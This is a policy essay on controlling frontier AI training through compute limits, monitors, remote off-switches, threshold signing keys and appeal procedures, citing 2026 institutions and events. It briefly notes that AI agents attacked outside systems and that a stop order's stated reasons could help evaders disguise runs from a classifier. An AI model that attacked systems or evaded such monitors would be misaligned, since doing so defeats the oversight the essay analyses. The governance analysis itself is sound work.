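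Capability tests measure the risk more directly than FLOP does. They could identify a dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the permit threshold. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and by then its owner may have copied it. The tests also cover only the dangers their designers thought of. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore prefer to keep computation as the trigger and use the tests to adjust the threshold.

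Whistleblowers can report things that no instrument records, such as a manager's reason for choosing an easier test. They may also help expose secret projects. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them at once. But whistleblowing depends on someone being willing to risk their career, and a regulator can't schedule or count on that. An accusation can also be mistaken or malicious, so investigators need time to check it before anyone stops a workload.

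## Who sets the rules, runs the monitor and holds the keys

Somebody has to decide whether a reading, a test score or a whistleblower's report justifies stopping a workload, and somebody has to be able to reverse that decision if it was wrong. For the permit rule, this work divides into six roles.

1. The rule-maker sets the limit of 10^25 FLOP and decides who can get a permit to exceed it.
2. The measurer collects the chip counts, hours and utilisation.
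3. The verifier tests whether those readings are true and complete.
4. The gate operator holds, slows or stops the job.
5. The key holder signs the licences that chips need, if the gate is in the hardware.
6. The appeal body hears the developer's complaint and can restart the job.

One organisation can fill several roles, and OpenAI fills nearly all of them for Control Room. This speeds up decisions but removes checks. An organisation that both takes the measurements and operates the gate can produce the reading that justifies its own order. One that both makes the rules and holds the keys could lower the limit and switch off a rival's cluster on the same day. Separating the roles adds a delay at each handover, and in every hour of delay a cluster of 100,000 chips can use about 1.4% of the computation allowed under the limit.

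### Four ways to divide the roles

| Arrangement | Who can stop a run | Who can prevent a wrongful stop | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer regulates itself | Its own managers | The same managers | The developer |
| The compute provider acts as intermediary | The provider | A court, if the contract gives the customer a claim | The provider, then its customers through higher prices |
| A national regulator decides | The regulator, by an order to the developer or provider | A court or tribunal that can suspend the order | Taxpayers, or companies through fees |
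| Several states share control | Enough of the states acting together | The states that refuse to take part, or a joint tribunal | The member states, by an agreed formula |

A developer knows its own systems best and can act within minutes. The pauses of 2026 show that developers sometimes stop their own training, but outsiders can't easily tell why. Anthropic says it moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a critic who says the company missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was postponing the work to protect its weights. A false statement to investors could bring legal action, so the company's explanation has some support. No outside body ordered the delay or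 could have extended it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Dario Amodei, who wants to slow the race, runs the company currently leading it. Amodei partly agrees. According to thezvi, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

A compute provider has less reason than the developer does to want a particular run finished, unless it has invested in the developer. If the law penalises the provider for failing to stop a breach, it will probably stop a small customer on weak evidence but hesitate to stop its largest one. A wrongly stopped customer can take its checkpoint elsewhere, but it has to find another 10,000 free chips. If the developer owns its cluster, it is also the provider, so this arrangement becomes self-regulation.

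A national regulator can bind every company in the country, and companies can challenge it in court. It can also act abruptly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, late on a Friday afternoon, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. It cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order covered access to finished models, not training, but it shows that a government can make a company restrict access without any lock on the chip.

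### Where present institutions fit

| Role | EU rules for general-purpose models | White House accord | US–China dialogue | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-maker | EU legislators; the Commission can update the threshold | Each company | None | Treaty members |
| Measurer | The developer | The company | None | Operators and states, plus inspectors' seals and cameras |
| Verifier | The Commission or experts it appoints | An internal team and an auditor the company hires | None | International inspectors |
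| Gate operator | The Commission, over access to the market | The company | None | None |
| Key holder | None | None | None | None |
| Appeal body | The EU's Court of Justice | None outside the company | None | Arbitration, for most disputes |

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the three AI bodies. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, far more than the example run costs.

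The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate its model.

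It is unclear how far these powers apply before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Commission opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents from several companies attacked outside systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission would presumably not intervene in the example run on day 29.

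The White House accord of September 2026 leaves most of these roles to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the one-page document sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what an auditor must test.

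At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January. These dates make the accord easier to check, since an outsider can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. But only the company can stop a run that the auditor finds unsafe.

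Other parts of the US government can act under existing law. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force considering how existing liability law applies to such companies. That task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

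### Amodei's second essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes a five-part law that would move several of these roles from companies to the state. Companies would have to assess risks, let outsiders test and audit their models, and accept evaluators who work on their premises. To slow development, they would also have to obey a speed limit meant to rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, and meet set safety standards before making models more capable. The government could block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law.

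The speed limit is a waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic will wait 14 days, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, its CEO, suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had proposed a similar rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, with a wait of perhaps nine months.

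Software could check most of such a rule by comparing the date training ended with the date of a research job. A person would still have to decide whether the research was meant to improve capabilities, because Anthropic exempts safety work from its own waiting period.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts Anthropic's commitment. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. In the essay, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Whether Anthropic lobbies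 for such a bill will be better evidence of its commitment than the essay is.

### The pause button

The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues would put more power in one place than any existing arrangement. A national regulator or an international body would set a FLOP quota for each chip, certify the hardware that enforces it, and approve firmware updates so that nobody could weaken the quota's enforcement. Chip owners would regularly apply for more compute. The authority could approve routine requests automatically and refuse a request if the chip had moved to a prohibited country, reached a banned user or come under a new restriction.

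Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxation. An employer withholds tax before paying wages, and the tax office audits the accounts later. In the same way, the licence would block excessive computing in advance, and inspections would look for whatever got past it. Like a tax office, the authority would need registers, inspectors and penalties, as well as a key.

One proposed mechanism, model locking, separates permission to train a model from permission to release it. Chips encrypt the weights as they produce them. The developer can test the model inside this locked environment but can't run it elsewhere until an oversight body provides a decryption key. The scheme could require several parties to authorise the release together. This would help against theft and hasty releases, but the developer could still misuse the model inside the locked environment.

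*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article in Mint by members of a research group, suggests a different approach that needs no signing key. Factories would stop producing chips that can train models and make only chips designed to run approved models, some with a model's weights built into the circuits. Large-scale training would become impractical as older chips wore out, and the group thinks the pause could last a decade or more. Nobody could turn the new chips off remotely, and lifting the restriction after a mistake would be slow because factories would have to start making training chips again.

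### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an oversight body modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check their records. The agency uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can verify whether a country is complying, but its inspectors can't shut down a reactor. If the agency finds a violation, its board can refer the country to the UN Security Council. A country can also expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, four years before its first nuclear test. Other countries can see when that happens, though, which gives them a warning.

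The treaty also doesn't require the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France to accept inspection, and they accept nuclear safeguards only voluntarily. But an agreement on frontier AI training would have to begin with inspections in the United States and China, because the leading developers are there.

A closer precedent may be the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The hardware firm Amodo cites it as a model in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The experiment let two rivals test instruments on one narrow measurement, the size of an explosion, without giving either control over the other's weapons. Counting the FLOP of one agreed training run would be a comparable first experiment.

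The US–China dialogue has not reached that stage. In September both governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel could help to explain an incident quickly, but it wouldn't measure, verify or stop anything. Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover best practices for testing advanced models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Bessent later said that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

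### Sharing a signing key

If several states did share control of a gate, none of them would want another to hold the key alone. For example, the United States, China, the European Union, India and an international inspectorate could each hold a share of the key, and any three of the five could sign an order to stop a cluster.

The mathematics can hide a secret number in a curve. Take the secret 7 and the curve

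f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x²

which has the value 7 at x = 0. The five parties receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so the first three parties can recover the secret as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. With only two points, infinitely many such curves fit, each with a different value at zero. Practical systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. The parties each calculate part of a signature, so they never have to assemble the secret itself. The chip sees one ordinary signature.

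Requiring more signatures makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely. In a simple model, the parties act independently, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to sign a wrongful order and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign a justified one.

| Signatures needed to stop a cluster | Chance that a wrongful order can succeed | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|
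| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of the five parties to agree looks best if abuse and deadlock do equal damage, but this assumes the parties are independent, and real ones are not. If three of them belong to one alliance, that alliance can stop anybody's cluster. If all five governments keep their shares on the same make of device, one hacker could get every share.

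A deadlock has the opposite effect when licences expire. The chips need signed permission to keep running, so they stop if too few parties sign. If each renewal needs four of five signatures, any two parties can shut down a cluster by not signing, and if it needs all five, any one can. If it needs three, blocking a renewal also takes three parties.

A veto also has a different effect in each system. If every stop order needed China's signature, China could block the other parties from shutting down its own clusters, even after a proven breach. Requiring its signature on every renewal would instead let China shut down American clusters by refusing to sign.

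With one-day licences, the example cluster alone needs 10,000 renewals a day. No official will read them, so each party would run software that signs routine requests. An attacker who took over that software could sign requests without stealing the key share, so the parties would have to inspect one another's signing systems as well as the data centres.

Milder actions could require fewer parties. Two might be enough for a one-day hold, while a longer stop would need three and a nationwide stop four.

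### A weapon for whoever holds the switch

Opponents of remote off-switches argue that they would endanger every country and company that depends on AI chips. A government could disable a rival's hospitals, banks and laboratories in a crisis, when it would be most tempted to break its promises. A criminal who stole the key could do the same for ransom. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the related complaint in Freedom Bunker that Amodei's plan discusses aligning AI for pages without discussing how to align the officials who would hold the switch.

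Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that the company's chips did not and should not have kill switches, because a built-in way to disable a chip would be a permanent weakness that attackers could exploit. He distinguished kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone.

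Four months later, Nvidia was developing location software that customers could choose to install, TRT World reported. China's internet regulator had asked the company whether such features could give Americans a backdoor into secure systems, and Nvidia firmly denied that they could. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software, but it has not accepted a kill switch. Software that reports a chip's location can't by itself stop the chip, though a buyer in Beijing may doubt that reporting will remain its only function.

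Supporters can reply that shared keys prevent any one party from acting alone, and that week-long licences would give anyone wrongly refused time to respond. They can also cite the Commerce Department's order as evidence that governments already have some of this power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that AI companies already have ways to shut down their systems and that lawmakers may have to require them, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026).

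This reply is fairly convincing for a regulator that already has authority over a domestic data centre, because courts can restrain the regulator. It is much weaker for chips abroad, where the lock would give the government holding the key a new power over owners who can't vote in its elections and may not be able to sue it.

### Trade secrets and users

A detailed monitor could seriously harm a developer by revealing confidential information, even if it never stops a job. The size and timing of the developer's runs may indicate when its next model will appear, and records of experiments could show competitors which ideas failed. Customers are exposed too, since a newspaper's or hospital's use of a model may be sensitive even if nobody reads its prompts. A regulator that collects such records from every company becomes an attractive target for spies.

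The standard reply is to use the confidential methods described earlier, which check a narrow claim and withhold all other information. One such claim is that certain chips were doing only inference. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

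Until such methods are ready, people have to examine the evidence themselves, and companies limit what they can see. thezvi judges that developers are letting evaluators in but, partly to protect intellectual property, giving them less than the employee-like access they promised. Gary McGraw, a security researcher quoted by The Indian Express, rejects the whole idea, comparing it to expecting cult members to report objectively on their cult. He wants companies to disclose their models' architecture, training data and testing instead, which would expose even more of what they want to keep secret.

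How much a company must reveal depends largely on the rule. To check a limit on total computation, a monitor needs chip-hours and utilisation, and perhaps a few replayed segments. Rules about the purpose of research require much more. Lifland and colleagues propose reserving a share of a company's computing, for instance 25%, for work whose code and outputs it must publish, with limited exceptions. Auditors then check that the work was published, so they don't have to decide what counts as safety research. This doesn't keep the work secret, but companies know in advance which computing they can't use for secret work.

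### The advantage of size

Compliance has fixed costs, such as meters, lawyers and audits. At $5 million a year, they would add about 36% to the cost of the example run but only 0.4% to a budget of $1.4 billion. Large companies can also afford to help write the rules. In early August 2026, after officials met the leading AI companies at the White House, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Ferguson has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat".

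A high threshold addresses much of this concern, because firms that stay well below it need no permit. Providers could include the meter with the computing they rent out, so that customers do not have to build their own. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would reject any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies, and any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious laboratories.

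But the answer weakens if regulators keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. It also doesn't help new companies that want to compete at the frontier, the rivals an incumbent would most like to stop. Amodei's waiting period might have the opposite effect, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier and gives everyone behind them time to catch up.

The risk of capture remains even if small firms are exempt. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn in an essay quoted by Common Dreams that regulators don't know how to judge a model's future dangers reliably. Case-by-case approval could then give companies official approval to continue dangerous work. Lifland and colleagues prefer a long-term system in which outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, but they consider it less robust to government malice or incompetence than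 simpler rules because risk is subjective. A FLOP limit is a cruder measure, but other people can check the number if an official bends the limit.

### States that refuse foreign control

A major power has little reason to let foreigners stop its computers. It might need them for defence, and it would suspect that inspectors were looking for military targets. If American chips came with a lock that the United States controlled, China could put more money into making its own chips. According to VOA, President Trump said at the November summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so both countries would probably refuse foreign control.

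States could share measurements while each keeps control of its own gate. Each country would stop its own unlawful runs, and the others would check that it had done so. If a country cheated, the others could leave the agreement, resume their own training or restrict trade, much as they can under nuclear treaties. Under this arrangement, no foreign party could shut down a country's runs, but a breach may continue while governments argue about the evidence.

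For now, the objection is nearly decisive against a key held by a foreign government. It is much weaker against a joint experiment on one cluster, which either side could end at any time. Amodei wants both cooperation with China and firm export controls, and thezvi supports the Chip Security Act. China may find it hard to treat chip tracking as a basis for trust when the same software enforces a trade restriction against it.

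### Notice, appeals and compensation

A fair procedure has to be fast, because most of the harm from a stop occurs while the developer waits. The procedure for the permit rule could work as follows.

| Stage | Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before the stop, or within an hour in an emergency | The developer learns which job, rule and reading are in question |
| Reasons | 24 hours | The authority gives written evidence that the developer can answer |
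| Emergency review | 72 hours | A reviewer who took no part in the order confirms it, changes it or restarts the job |
| Full appeal | 14 days | An independent body hears both sides and decides |
| Expiry | 14 days | The order lapses unless the appeal body extends it |

These deadlines are illustrative. At the example cluster's rent, the developer loses $480,000 before it receives full reasons, $1.4 million before the emergency review, and $6.7 million, nearly half the cost of the run, if it has to wait for the full appeal. The emergency reviewer should therefore be able to replace a stop with a milder restriction, such as running at half speed or a cap below the limit.

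EU law already requires some of this at earlier stages. According to Mondaq, a request for information to a model developer must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A stop order can do more immediate harm than a request for documents, so it should come with at least as much explanation.

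Giving reasons can help an evader learn how the classifier works and design a better disguise. The authority can disclose the reading and the rule but share the classifier's details only with the reviewer. Secret intelligence is harder to handle, but one option is to have an advocate with security clearance challenge it on the developer's behalf without showing it to them.

Compensating developers for pauses to lawful jobs gives the authority a reason to be careful, but it might also make the authority pause too few jobs. If the authority paused jobs for a day on a single signal of the kind discussed earlier, where only one flag in 54 was correct, it would stop 53 lawful jobs to catch one breach. It would owe about $25 million for those 53 if each cost as much as the job in the example. If it paid nothing, honest developers would have to cover its mistakes. One compromise would be to pay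 nothing for the first day and pay the rent after that, unless the developer caused the doubt by withholding records or disabling a meter.

A developer's losses can also exceed the rent. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A tribunal cannot restore a lost lead, so a quick review is more valuable than a generous payment.

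The authority should record every order, refusal and appeal in a log, with the readings, the version of the rule, the people who approved it and the time. Each entry can include a hash of the one before, so later deletions or changes break the chain. An outside auditor needs a recent copy because the authority could otherwise rewrite the whole chain. The full log would expose companies' training schedules, so the public would see only totals: how many jobs the authority stopped, for how long, and how many of those orders the appeal body reversed.
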